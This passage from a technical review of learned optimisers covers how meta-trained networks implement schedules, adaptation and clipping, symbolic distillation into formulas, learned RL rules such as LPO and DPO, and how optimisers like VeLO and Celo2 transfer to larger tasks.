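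There are theoretical reasons to expect warm-up in some settings. *Where Does Warm-Up Come From?* (2026) derives warm-up followed by decay from a convergence proof for norm-constrained optimisers, which limit the size of each step. The step size in the proof is

$$\eta(\Delta) = \frac{\Delta}{\mathcal{K}(\Delta)}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the current loss and its minimum, and $\mathcal{K}$ comes from an assumption about how curvature depends on that gap. If $\mathcal{K}$ were $1 + \Delta^2$, for instance, the step size would be 0.1 at a gap of 10, 0.5 at a gap of 1, and 0.1 again at a gap of 0.1.

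This reasoning does not explain the learned warm-up on linear regression. A quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, so $\mathcal{K}$ would be constant and the formula would give only decay. A closer parallel is the classical Chebyshev method for quadratics, which combines momentum with step sizes that vary in a fixed pattern. When the largest curvature is 19 times the smallest, the method's step sizes start in the proportions 1, 1.68, 1.52 and 1.44 and settle at 1.39. The learned schedule might be a drawn-out version of this pattern, but confirming that would require a step-by-step comparison.

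The evidence for the learned schedule is observational, but an experimenter could test it fairly directly by holding the state's position along the drift path constant while leaving every other direction free. The effective learning rate should then stop changing with time, and the optimiser should do worse on linear regression and MNIST. Multiplying its output by the missing schedule should restore performance. The intervention should make little difference on Rosenbrock and two moons.

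VeLO receives the fraction of training completed as an input, so it does not need to track time internally. Metz and colleagues recorded the average size of its steps as VeLO trained a small image classifier and a five-layer transformer. The steps grew quickly, shrank quickly, grew again slowly for much of the run, and shrank once more near the end. The team had not seen a schedule with this long, slow growth before. Adam and momentum took steps of relatively constant size on the same problems. Step size depends on the size of the gradients as well as the effective learning rate, so part of VeLO's pattern may come from the gradients.

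Changing the time input gave firmer evidence. Across planned run lengths of 1,000 to 10,000 steps, the loss fell sharply just before the end of each run. In a larger experiment on 620 tasks, Metz and colleagues split each run in two and compared ways of continuing after the break. One method let the step count run past the original total and gave the worst final loss in 52 per cent of cases. Another raised the planned total to cover both parts and gave the best final loss of the continuation methods in 49 per cent. Both kept the rest of the optimiser state, so the difference must come from the time input. This shows that VeLO relies on the time input, but because the experiment compared final losses, it doesn't show that the input acts only through the step size.

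A learned schedule may also hurt performance. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) train a small network to supply only the update rule and leave the learning rate and schedule to the user. They attribute the failure of an earlier optimiser, Celo, on large tasks to its learned schedule. The two designs also differ in other ways, including how they normalise the network's output, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the schedule.

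### Adaptation to past gradients

To study the effect of past gradients, Maheswaranathan and colleagues repeated their search for fixed points with the gradient held at various nonzero values. On linear regression, Rosenbrock and two moons, these points formed an S-shaped curve. Large positive and large negative gradients pull the state along opposite arms of the curve. The update function becomes shallower towards the end of either arm, so after several large gradients in a row the optimiser responds less strongly to the next one.

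RMSProp achieves something similar by different means. If the gradient stays at $g^*$, its average squared gradient $s$ settles at $(g^*)^2$. Leaving out the small constant $\epsilon$, the response to a new gradient $g$ is then

$$\Delta\theta(g) = -\frac{\alpha\, g}{\sqrt{\rho\,(g^*)^2 + (1-\rho)\,g^2}}$$

and the slope at $g = 0$ has size $\alpha / (\sqrt{\rho}\,|g^*|)$. Ten times the gradient therefore means a tenth of the effective learning rate, without limit.

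The one-unit optimiser $h_{t+1} = \tanh(0.9\,h_t + g_t)$, used earlier to show where linearisation fails, also adapts its step size. Its fixed points trace an S-shaped curve as the constant gradient varies, and its effective learning rate at a fixed point $h^*$ is proportional to $1 - \tanh^2(0.9\,h^*)$. The table gives both rates relative to their values at a gradient of 0.01.

| Constant gradient | RMSProp | One tanh unit |
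|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.49 |

The tanh unit's rate levels off at about half its maximum because $h$ cannot exceed 1. A trained GRU has many units and can cover a wider range, but its state is also bounded, so its learning rate cannot keep falling in proportion to the gradient as RMSProp's does.

The two mechanisms also treat signs differently. RMSProp squares the gradient, so gradients of 1 and −1 lead to the same state, whereas in the tanh unit they lead to opposite states. If the gradient alternates between 1 and −1, RMSProp lowers its rate exactly as it would for a constant gradient of 1. The tanh unit's state alternates between about 0.5 and −0.5, and its relative rate stays at 0.83 instead of dropping to 0.52. Gradients alternate when an optimiser keeps overshooting along a steep direction, which is when a lower rate would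 help. Feeding the trained optimisers alternating gradients would show whether they share this weakness, which fixed points for constant gradients cannot show.

The tanh example also weakens the S-shaped curve as evidence, since a saturating unit produces one without any training. Comparing the trained optimisers with untrained GRUs would show how much meta-training adds. One sign of tuning is that, on each task, the lowest learning rate on the curve was close to the best fixed rate for momentum. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suggest that momentum needs a low rate at all times in case a large gradient arrives, while the learned optimiser can raise its rate as the gradients shrink. They think this partly explains the learned optimiser's better performance.

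That explanation implies a test. At each step, one could rescale the part of the update that depends on the current gradient, so that its slope at zero always equals a chosen constant:

$$\Delta\theta = w^\top F(h,0) + \frac{\alpha_0}{\alpha(h)}\, w^\top\big(F(h,g) - F(h,0)\big)$$

This removes the adaptation but keeps the momentum offset. If $\alpha_0$ is set to the highest rate on the curve, large gradients should cause instability, and if it is set to the lowest, the optimiser should lose much of its advantage over momentum. The rescaling would also remove any schedule, so Rosenbrock and two moons would be the cleanest tasks for this test.

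On MNIST, the line of zero-gradient fixed points replaces the S-shaped curve. The eigenvalue along this line is close to 1, so a displaced state hardly returns, and its position on the line can store a parameter's learning rate over many steps. RMSProp's state decays much faster. With $\rho = 0.9$, 20 steps of zero gradient shrink $s$ to 12 per cent of its initial value and nearly triple the effective learning rate.

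VeLO also takes the training loss as an input and can adapt to it. Metz and colleagues used VeLO to train an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and gave it the loss on validation images, which the classifier did not train on, instead of the training loss. Little changed until the classifier began to overfit, after which VeLO took smaller steps and the overfitting seemed milder. Because only this input differed between the runs, the experiment shows that it affects the step size on this task, but not how the network computes the response.

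### Different rates for different layers

In the network that the MNIST optimiser trained, biases had lower effective learning rates than weights, and later layers had higher rates than earlier ones. Maheswaranathan and colleagues call this correlational. Since the optimiser's only input is gradients and every parameter starts from the same hidden state, two parameters with identical gradient histories receive identical updates, wherever they are in the network. The differences must therefore come from the gradients. The team suspects that the line of fixed points keeps the hidden states apart once the gradients have separated them.

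It is still unknown which property of the gradients matters. It could be their typical size, their noise, or how long they keep the same sign. One way to test the influence of size would be to rescale the bias gradients to the typical size of the weight gradients before the optimiser receives them. If size is the cause, the two learning rates should then move together.

Two experiments could test whether the differences help. One is to move all the hidden states to the same point on the line during a run and check whether the loss rises. The other is to give ordinary momentum the learned rates for each layer and see whether it performs better.

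VeLO's steps vary far more, differing by up to six orders of magnitude between tensors (the arrays that hold, for example, one layer's weights) of the same model. Metz and colleagues found nothing comparable in the hand-written optimisers they examined. VeLO's updates depend on more than the gradient of a single parameter. It runs a 512-unit LSTM for each tensor, with inputs that include the mean and variance of the parameter values. The LSTM sets the weights of a tiny network that updates the individual parameters. The team recorded the LSTM's outputs on about 100 tasks and projected them onto a two-dimensional map. Outputs from similar tasks lay close together, as did outputs from similar points in training. The map suggests that VeLO uses different update rules in different situations, but it does not show what the rules are or whether the differences improve training.

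### The four tasks compared

| Mechanism | Linear regression | Rosenbrock | Two moons | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | One or two modes | One dominant mode | One or two modes | Several modes |
| Clipping | Hardly used | Much used | Curve saturates | Curve bends back |
| Schedule | Warm-up, then decay | Not clear | Not clear | Warm-up, then decay |
| Adaptation | S-shaped curve | S-shaped curve | S-shaped curve | Line of fixed points |
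| Rates by layer | No layers | No layers | No lasting difference, since all states converge | Lower for biases, higher for later layers |

The comparison suggests that meta-training adjusts the mechanisms to the task, but it is weak evidence about which features of a task matter. The team analysed only the best optimiser for each task, so some differences between columns may reflect the training run rather than the task. The backward bend on MNIST is an exception, because it recurred across seeds. The tasks also differ in many ways. Linear regression and MNIST, the two tasks with a clear schedule, are far apart in size, convexity and gradient noise, and the table does not show why these two have one.

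Changing one property at a time would be more informative. For example, one could add noise to the gradients of linear regression, meta-train a new optimiser, and check whether a line of fixed points replaces the S-shaped curve.

Momentum is the only mechanism in the table that the team ran by itself, and only for the early linear-regression optimiser that matched tuned momentum. Isolating the others will be harder because a single hidden state carries all of them. In the tanh unit, the same number acts as the velocity and controls the learning rate, so clamping it to remove adaptation would also remove momentum. Any experiment that clamps part of a GRU's state needs a control that clamps an equally large part in a random direction, since a loss of performance might otherwise reflect general damage.

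## Turning a learned update rule into a short formula

Symbolic distillation avoids the problem of separating mechanisms that share a hidden state. It treats a learned optimiser as a black box and fits a short formula to its recorded inputs and outputs. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, applied it to recurrent optimisers in four steps:

1. Meta-train a network as an optimiser in the usual way.
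2. Run it on some tasks, and at each step record its inputs and the parameter change that it outputs.
3. Search for an expression that predicts the outputs from the inputs.
4. Run that expression as an optimiser in place of the network.

The search uses symbolic regression, which looks for the form of an equation as well as its constants. Zheng and colleagues kept a population of 200 candidate equations, altered them at random (for example, by swapping an operator or deleting a term), and retained the ones that fitted best. The building blocks included arithmetic, powers, roots, exponentials and S-shaped functions such as tanh, which can act as soft clipping. The search also scored each candidate's complexity, so it returned equations ranging from simple to elaborate. It used 5,000 recorded samples and took five hours on an ordinary processor.

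The formula takes the last 20 values of each input instead of keeping a hidden state, so each value drops out abruptly after 20 steps rather than fading.

The quality of the fit is usually given as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (u - \hat u)^2}{\sum (u - \bar u)^2}$$

where $u$ is the network's output, $\hat u$ the formula's and $\bar u$ the average of $u$. A perfect fit scores 1, and a formula that always predicts the average scores 0.

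Zheng and colleagues first tested the search on known rules. It recovered gradient descent exactly. For momentum with $\beta = 0.6$, it gave the five latest gradients weights of 1, 0.6, 0.35, 0.22 and 0.12, close to the correct 1, 0.6, 0.36, 0.22 and 0.13. It did less well on Adam, where the fit had an $R^2$ of 0.89 on gradients from a large image classifier but only 0.25 and 0.31 in a separate test on two small problems. Since Adam does have a short formula, a low $R^2$ can mean that the search failed rather than that the rule is complicated.

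### The formulas found in recurrent optimisers

One of the networks was an LSTM of the kind that Andrychowicz and colleagues built, with raw gradients as its input. After meta-training on small MNIST classifiers, it yielded

$$\Delta\theta_t = 0.013\, e^{-0.835\,\mathrm{asinh}(t)} \left( \mathrm{erfc}\Big( \sinh(g_t) + \sum_{i=0}^{19} c_i \tanh(g_{t-i}) \Big) - 1 \right)$$

The function $\mathrm{erfc}(z) - 1$ falls from 1 to −1 as $z$ rises, so it points the step against the gradients and limits its size. The sum over past gradients is a form of momentum. The factor in front is a decaying schedule that falls to 8 per cent of its initial value by step 10 and 1.2 per cent by step 100. Maheswaranathan and colleagues had found clipping, momentum and schedules in their optimisers by a quite different method, which makes all three more believable here.

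The schedule also shows that a formula can fit the LSTM's updates without describing how the LSTM produces them. Like the GRU optimisers, the LSTM had no input for the step number $t$, so any shrinking of its steps must come from its hidden state or the gradients. Both change with $t$ in the recorded runs, so the search can use $t$ in their place. On a task where the gradients stay large for longer, the formula would still shrink its steps on the same schedule, but the LSTM might not.

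The same LSTM design produced equations of quite different forms when Zheng and colleagues meta-trained it on other problems. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the result resembled Adam, with a weighted sum of recent gradients divided by the root of their summed squares. On another MNIST classifier it was

$$\Delta\theta_t = -0.02\, g_t - 0.01\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t g_{t-1}) \sinh\sqrt{a_t^{2.2} + 0.7\,a_{t-1}^{2.3} + 0.5\,a_{t-3}^{1.7} + 0.2\,a_{t-4}^{2.1}}$$

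with $a_t = \mathrm{asinh}(g_t)$, and with roots and powers redefined to keep the sign of their argument. This rule takes longer steps when successive gradients agree. If the latest gradient is 1, the one before it was also 1 and earlier ones were zero, the change is −0.034. If the one before was −1, the change is −0.015. But the fit scored only 0.54. When Zheng and colleagues removed the hyperbolic functions from the building blocks, the search found an equation that reached back seven steps instead of four, and it scored 0.53. The data hardly separate the two, so the individual terms of either one are weak evidence about what the LSTM does.

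Distillation worked much better on optimisers whose inputs had already gone through part of Adam. Two of these inputs were $\hat m = m/\sqrt{s}$ and $\hat g = g/\sqrt{s}$, with $m$ and $s$ the running averages that Adam uses. The best network was a small LSTM with a third input of the same general kind. Its formula was

$$\Delta\theta_t = -\sum_{x}\sum_{\tau=0}^{L} W_{x,\tau}\;\gamma\tanh\!\left(\frac{x_{t-\tau}}{\gamma}\right)$$

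where $x$ runs over the three inputs. This is a weighted sum of softly clipped values, and it took the same form whatever the random seed and whichever of three problems the team used for meta-training. It scored 0.88 in one test and 0.94 in others. The formula is short partly because the inputs do so much of the work, since $\hat m$ multiplied by a learning rate is already Adam's step. What the formula describes is the LSTM's addition to Adam, which seems to have been little more than clipping and further averaging.

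Zheng and colleagues compared formulas with networks by meta-training on one MNIST classifier and testing on a deeper one. The table gives the average loss.

| Learned optimiser | Network | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradients, improved meta-training | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Adam-style inputs | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Adam-style inputs, improved meta-training | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Adam-style inputs, smaller LSTM | 0.09 | 0.10 |
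| The same with the third input | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Every formula performed slightly worse than its network. With Adam-style inputs, the gap was 0.01 or 0.02, within the reported spread of 0.04 to 0.09.

The formula needs far less memory than an LSTM, which stores a hidden state for every parameter, so Zheng and colleagues could keep the formula's form, make its constants trainable, and continue meta-training on ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23.5 million parameters. The tuned formula reached 95.40 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 95.31 for the best of 12 settings of gradient descent with momentum. It had reached 91.3 per cent before the tuning, so its small lead came from adjusting the constants after distillation. With the tuned constants fixed, it also beat AdamW, a variant of Adam, on six language tasks, though AdamW ran at a single learning rate. The experiment shows that a rule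 of this form scales, but it does not show whether the LSTM's own rule would have, because the LSTM was too large to run on ResNet-50.

### Learned rules for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards. Its policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and its return is the total reward it collects, usually with later rewards discounted. A value function predicts the return from each state. The advantage $A$ of an action is its expected return minus the policy's average return in that state. The learned rules below change an agent's weights, whereas some other networks learn from reward by changing only their activations.

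*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) gives an early example, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), which was meta-trained on grid worlds and other toy tasks. LPG is an LSTM that reads a stretch of the agent's experience backwards and sets targets for the policy and for 30 further numbers that the agent outputs in each state. Nobody specified what these numbers should mean. After meta-training, a small network could recover the true value function from them almost as accurately as from a standard learned value, and for several discount rates at once. This probing result shows what information the numbers hold. LPG then trained agents that beat human scores on 14 Atari games, although it remained behind the best hand-written algorithms.

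### Discovered Policy Optimisation

Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, learned a much smaller part of the algorithm, small enough to draw. They started from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Let $r = \pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)$ be the factor by which an update changes an action's probability. PPO maximises the average of

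$$\min\big(rA,\; \mathrm{clip}(r, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big) = rA - f(r,A)$$

$$f(r,A) = \max\big(0,\; (r - \mathrm{clip}(r, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon))\,A\big)$$

The penalty $f$ is an example of a drift function. *Mirror Learning* (2022) proves that PPO's penalty can be replaced by many others without losing the guarantee that each update improves the policy. The replacement must never be negative, and at $r = 1$ both its value and its slope must be zero. (The guarantee assumes exact maximisation, which practical algorithms only approximate.)

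Lu and colleagues used a network with 128 hidden units for the drift function. They added its output to PPO's penalty and built the network so that the three conditions held automatically. If PPO's penalty had already been the best available, the network could have learned to add nothing. They meta-trained with evolution strategies, which means perturbing the network's weights at random, training a complete agent under each perturbation, and moving the weights towards the perturbations that led to higher final returns. The only training environment was Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. They called the result Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO).

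Because the learned part depends only on $r$ and $A$, a single picture can show all of it. Lu and colleagues computed the slope

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial r}\big[rA - f(r,A)\big]$$

over a grid of values and drew it as a heat map, with separate curves for fixed advantages. Where the slope is positive, the update pushes the action's probability up. In PPO the slope equals $A$ until $r$ leaves the permitted range in the direction that $A$ favours, and from there it is zero.

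LPO's map differed from PPO's in two main ways. For actions with a negative advantage, the slope turned positive once the probability had fallen far enough, which Lu and colleagues call rollback. PPO only stops pushing the probability down at that point, and updates for other states can still lower it because one network sets all the probabilities. LPO raises it again, so the agent keeps trying actions that currently look poor. The second difference, which they call cautious optimism, applies to actions with a positive advantage. LPO's push to make these actions more likely weakened gradually as $r$ grew, and it weakened soonest for the largest advantages, which may be estimation errors.

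They then wrote a formula with both features by hand:

$$f(r,A) = \begin{cases} \max\big(0,\; (r-1)A - 2\tanh((r-1)A/2)\big) & A \ge 0 \\ \max\big(0,\; A\ln r - 0.6\tanh(A\ln r/0.6)\big) & A < 0 \end{cases}$$

Using this penalty in place of PPO's gives Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO). Differentiating the DPO objective with respect to $r$ shows how the features arise. The slope is $A/\cosh^2((r-1)A/2)$ for $A > 0$ and $r > 1$, $A\,(1 - \tanh^2(A\ln r/0.6)/r)$ for $A < 0$ and $r < 1$, and $A$ elsewhere. The table compares this slope with PPO's at $\epsilon = 0.2$.

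| Advantage | Ratio $r$ | PPO slope | DPO slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.28 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.97 |
| −1 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.20 |
| −1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.07 |

When an action's probability has doubled, an advantage of 4 produces a weaker push than an advantage of 1. Rollback begins at about $r = 0.56$ for an advantage of −1 and at about 0.70 for −2.

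Lu and colleagues ran PPO, LPO and DPO with ten random seeds in each of several simulated robot environments, using settings others had chosen for PPO. DPO matched LPO, and both beat PPO in most environments, although LPO had been meta-trained only on Ant. On Ant, policies also stayed more random under LPO and DPO than under PPO. The team did not fit the formula to match this randomness, so the agreement between LPO and DPO is separate evidence that the formula captures what matters in LPO.

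The formula leaves out the sharp spikes that LPO's map had near $r = 1$. Adding them did not improve performance, and the team suspects that they are artefacts of the network's design. Some of the features that the formula keeps may come from LPO's starting point, which had PPO's penalty built in. When Lu and colleagues meta-trained a drift function without that penalty, it clipped only for negative advantages and performed much worse than LPO.

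### DiscoRL's predictions

Later work returned to the broader aim of LPG. In *disco rl*, their summary of a paper in *Nature*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe DiscoRL, a rule in the form of a neural network that defines the loss for an agent's policy and for extra predictions with no preset meaning. They meta-trained one version on 57 Atari games, using a large population of agents, and it performed well in environments not used in its training.

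They found that the extra predictions contained information about what would happen a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards and the entropy of the policy (how random its choices will be). An ordinary value function predicts rewards but isn't trained to track entropy, so the rule appears to have the agent predict more than the standard quantities. As with LPG, this analysis shows what the agent learns to predict but doesn't provide a formula for how the rule uses those predictions.

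### When distillation keeps the performance

*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested symbolic distillation on several learned rules. The formulas were fitted to synthetic inputs, which covered a wider range than recorded training runs would have. Each rule was meta-trained only once, so the comparisons give little information about how results vary between meta-training runs.

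For LPO, agents trained with the formulas earned about the same returns as agents trained with the networks. But the formula for the version trained on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, lost the guarantee that the network had by construction. Its slope at $r = 1$ is $A/1.74$ for advantages below 1.74, whereas mirror learning requires a slope of zero. It is also negative at some points, such as $r = 1.5$ and $A = -1$, which mirror learning does not allow. Near $r = 1$ the formula cancels 57 per cent of the push on every action, much as a lower learning rate would, which may be why the agents still learned.

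Results were worse for a learned optimiser with eight inputs: the parameter, its gradient and six running averages of the gradient. One of its formulas produced invalid numbers in new environments. The method failed completely on OPEN, a learned optimiser for reinforcement learning that here had 20 inputs, including the depth of the layer and the progress of training. The formula found for OPEN on Ant simplifies to

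$$-0.00041 - 0.00014\,c\,\xi$$

where $\xi$ is random noise and $c$ always lies between 0.76 and 1. The gradient affects only $c$, and only through the size of one slow average, so the rule ignores which way is downhill.

Goldie and colleagues did not attempt formulas for recurrent rules. With a window of 20 steps, as in Zheng's method, a rule with about 20 inputs would need over 380 variables. They instead trained new networks to copy these rules. The copies of LPG did at least as well as the original on average, with wide uncertainty, but the copies of recurrent OPEN did poorly. The team had trained the copies of OPEN on sequences of up to 100 steps, while the optimiser has to run for an agent's entire training, which can take tens of thousands of steps.

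They also asked a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to propose rules as code, starting from a hand-written algorithm. Its replacements for LPO performed worse than the network in the training environments but had the best results in new ones. The team recommends this method over symbolic distillation when a good starting algorithm exists. It can't replace distillation for reverse engineering, because the language model writes a new rule and we learn nothing about the network from its code.

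### Searching for a program directly

Researchers can also skip the network and search for a readable rule from the outset. Chen, Liang and colleagues found the optimiser Lion in this way in 2023, by evolving programs. The cost is high: according to Goldie and colleagues, a single search evaluated 30,000 functions, even though it began from hand-written optimisers. Leaving out weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, Lion's rule is

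$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(0.9\,m_t + 0.1\,g_t\big), \qquad m_{t+1} = 0.99\,m_t + 0.01\,g_t$$

This formula can be understood without distillation. Every parameter moves by exactly $\alpha$ at each step, and a new gradient can reverse the direction only if it opposes the average $m$ and is more than nine times as large. The formula does not explain why steps of equal size should train networks well, or why the latest gradient should count for 10 per cent of the step and only 1 per cent of the updated average. Answering those questions takes theory and experiments that change one part at a time, as it does for Adam.

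### Why a close fit can still fail

Symbolic regression measures a formula's error on states the network reached, or on synthetic ones. When the formula runs by itself, each step determines the next gradient, so the formula's errors feed back into its inputs.

A formula can closely fit a learned rule's recorded updates and still diverge when run as an optimiser. Suppose the loss is $f(\theta) = \tfrac12\theta^2$, whose gradient is $\theta$, and the learned rule is $\Delta\theta = -1.95\,g$. Each step multiplies $\theta$ by −0.95, so $\theta$ alternates in sign and converges to zero. If distillation returns $\Delta\theta = -2.05\,g$, the formula has an $R^2$ of about 0.997 on the recorded run, but each step multiplies $\theta$ by −1.05. Starting from 1, the learned rule reaches 0.006 after 100 steps, and the formula reaches about 130. By then the gradients are also far larger than any in the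 data, so nothing constrained the formula's shape there. Fast optimisers are particularly prone to this problem because they often take steps close to the largest that are stable in the steepest direction.

Small constant errors can do damage too, since they add up. The constant in the OPEN formula would move a parameter by 4.1 over 10,000 steps, even if its gradient were zero throughout.

Zheng and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they took three formulas of different complexity from their best network and used each to train ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Training with the formulas that had complexity scores of 10 and 100 gave 93.5 and 95.4 per cent accuracy. The formula with a score of 200 gave 12.0 per cent, barely above the 10 per cent expected from guessing, and the team attributes such failures to overfitting. Goldie and colleagues found that the closest-fitting formula consistently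 gave the best returns among their candidates, but they had capped the size of their expressions, which limits overfitting.

LPO was a favourable case because its rule has only two underlying inputs and no memory, so an investigator can compare the formula with the network at every plausible combination of values. For a recurrent optimiser, one could instead train with the formula, give the network the same gradients, record the steps it would have taken, and refit the formula to those steps. The network's hidden state has to be updated along the formula's path, because the network's step can depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one.

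## How learned optimisers transfer to new tasks, sizes and training lengths

A learned optimiser transfers if it works on problems that differ from those in its meta-training. The new problem may come from another task family, involve a larger model, or run for more steps. Most tests change all three at once, so it is seldom clear which change caused a failure. Hand-written optimisers transfer well partly because people choose a new learning rate for each problem, so comparing them with learned optimisers means little unless we know how much tuning each received.

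### Early results and the trouble with long runs

Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017), in *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize*, meta-trained a recurrent optimiser on a varied collection of small problems. They then used it to train two large image classifiers on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs, for thousands of steps. These classifiers were much larger than the meta-training problems, but complete ImageNet runs are usually much longer. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) describes a successor that needed no tuning. It was compared with Adam and momentum, for which only the learning rates were tuned. It roughly matched them on a small CIFAR-10 classifier and did slightly worse on shrunken ImageNet images.

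Learned optimisers often diverge when they run for longer than they did in meta-training. Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, studied this on a quadratic loss with curvature matrix $H$. Their simplified optimiser adds a learned matrix $P$ to an ordinary gradient step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - (\alpha I + P)\,\nabla f(\theta_t)$$

If the minimum is at zero and there is no noise, each step multiplies $\theta$ by $A = I - (\alpha I + P)H$. The parameters cannot diverge if every eigenvalue of $A$ lies between −1 and 1. For a symmetric $P$, this holds if all eigenvalues of $P$ lie between $-\alpha$ and $2/\lambda_{\max}(H) - \alpha$, where $\lambda_{\max}(H)$ is the largest curvature.

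A violation of the lower limit can go unnoticed in a short run. For example, if a parameter has curvature 0.1 and a learned term of −0.01, which points slightly uphill, each step with $\alpha = 0$ multiplies the error by 1.001. The error grows by about 10 per cent in 100 steps, which progress on other parameters could easily outweigh, but about 22,000-fold in 10,000 steps. Setting $\alpha = 0.02$ changes the factor to 0.999, so the error shrinks.

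Harrison and colleagues' optimiser, STAR, includes such a hand-written term. STAR also rescales the network's output much as Adam rescales gradients, and strong weight decay during meta-training keeps the learned part small. In the quadratic model, ideal rescaling raises the upper limit to $2/\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(H)} - \alpha$. Ignoring $\alpha$, a largest curvature of 100 gives a limit of 0.2 instead of 0.02. After meta-training on a single small network, STAR trained a transformer with 175 times as many parameters for five times as many steps.

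VeLO relied instead on broad meta-training, which covered image classifiers, language models, autoencoders and other learned optimisers. Metz and colleagues tested it on 83 small tasks of similar kinds, each for 10,000 steps. For comparison, they tried 15 learning rates for Adam on each task and 1,000 combinations of settings for NAdamW, a more flexible relative. Without any tuning, VeLO beat Adam on every task and usually beat NAdamW. On about half of the tasks, Adam needed more than four times as many steps as VeLO to reach the same loss.

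Those tasks were close to VeLO's meta-training tasks, so the result is better evidence about new problems within familiar families than about distant ones. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out that VeLO does need one setting, the total number of training steps, which the user has to give in advance. According to the developers of Celo2, a later optimiser, VeLO failed to generalise to models with more than 600 million parameters. When Moudgil and colleagues used VeLO to train agents on Atari games, the agents' returns levelled off far below those they reached with AdamW.

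### Optimisers that trained only on tiny networks

Three recent projects instead used very little meta-training. Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues published *Celo* in 2025 and followed it with Celo2 in February 2026. The third project, an October 2026 optimiser by Choi and colleagues, forms each update as a weighted sum of averaged past gradients.

| | Celo | Celo2 | Gradient-history optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
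| Meta-training tasks | Four image classifiers with about 2,400 parameters each | The same four | Four networks with 2,142 to 8,450 parameters |
| Longest meta-training run | 2,000 steps | 2,000 steps | 160 steps |
| Meta-training cost | 24 GPU-hours | 4.5 GPU-hours | 0.87 GPU-hours |
| Main tests | 17 small vision, language and other tasks | Language models, ImageNet, Atari | BERT, GPT, vision and graph models |
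| Tuning of competitors | Learning rate, or 1,000 combinations for NAdamW | Learning rate, plus weight decay for language models | None |
| Tuning of the learned optimiser | None | Learning rate, plus weight decay for language models | None |

An optimiser's score on each test was tuned Adam's final loss divided by its own, so a score above 1 beats Adam. Celo's scores on runs of 2,000 steps averaged 1.20 over the middle half of the results, and it also beat NAdamW. VeLO's design scored only 0.96 when meta-trained on the same four tasks as Celo. The original VeLO scored 1.41, but the 17 test tasks were far more like its meta-training tasks than Celo's. Celo became unstable on AlgoPerf, a benchmark of much larger training problems.

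Celo2 trained language models with 30 million, 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The largest was over half a million times the size of its meta-training networks, and on that model Celo2 did better than both VeLO and tuned AdamW. On ImageNet it ran stably for 50,000 steps, 25 times the length of its longest meta-training run, and reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. However, all the optimisers began to overfit on ImageNet at about 66 per cent test accuracy, so faster training was of limited use there. On three Atari games Celo2 roughly matched AdamW.

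Choi and colleagues compared their optimiser with Adam, plain gradient descent and momentum, all at default settings. The language models in these tests were small, with two layers each. In the first row for each language model, Adam is used for the embeddings and the output layer.

| Test | Learned | Adam | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, validation loss | 3.463 | 3.810 | 6.222 |
| BERT, learned optimiser updates everything | 3.889 | 3.815 | – |
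| GPT, validation loss | 4.250 | 4.268 | 4.686 |
| GPT, learned optimiser updates everything | 4.299 | 4.268 | – |
| Vision transformer, test accuracy at lowest validation loss | 31.13% | 27.61% | 32.54% |
| Vision transformer, final test accuracy | 31.74% | 27.95% | 31.22% |
| Nine graph tests, mean accuracy | 76.47% | 73.78% | 73.04% |

The optimiser remained stable in the BERT run, which lasted 100,000 steps, 625 times as long as any run in meta-training. It is less clear that it is better than a hand-written optimiser, because it lost to untuned Adam when it updated all the parameters of a language model.

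### How much the learned part contributes

Celo uses a small LSTM to set a single step size for the whole model, based on the loss and the progress of training, and a tiny network to propose a change for each parameter. The team trained the tiny network first, froze it, and then trained the LSTM. Training both together lowered the score from 1.20 to 0.89, which the team attributes to overfitting on the four tasks.

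Other ablations tested the learned update rule and the learned schedule separately. The learned rule without its schedule scored 0.99, about level with tuned Adam, and Adam with the learned schedule scored 1.06. Both learned parts together scored 1.20, so on these small tasks the learned rule outperformed Adam's rule when both used the learned schedule.

On AlgoPerf, Celo's learned update rule was the weak part. Training was unstable when Celo's schedule was combined with that rule. With Adam's rule, the same schedule could train these larger models, though it still trailed the tuned competitors. This conflicts with *Celo2*, which blames the learned schedule. Celo's rule may have chosen usable directions but badly sized steps, which would reconcile the two accounts. Running Celo's schedule with Celo2's rule on AlgoPerf would help to test this.

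Celo2 takes control of step size away from the network almost entirely. It divides each input by its typical size within the tensor, and then does the same to the network's output $u$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, \frac{u_t}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}(u_t^2)}}$$

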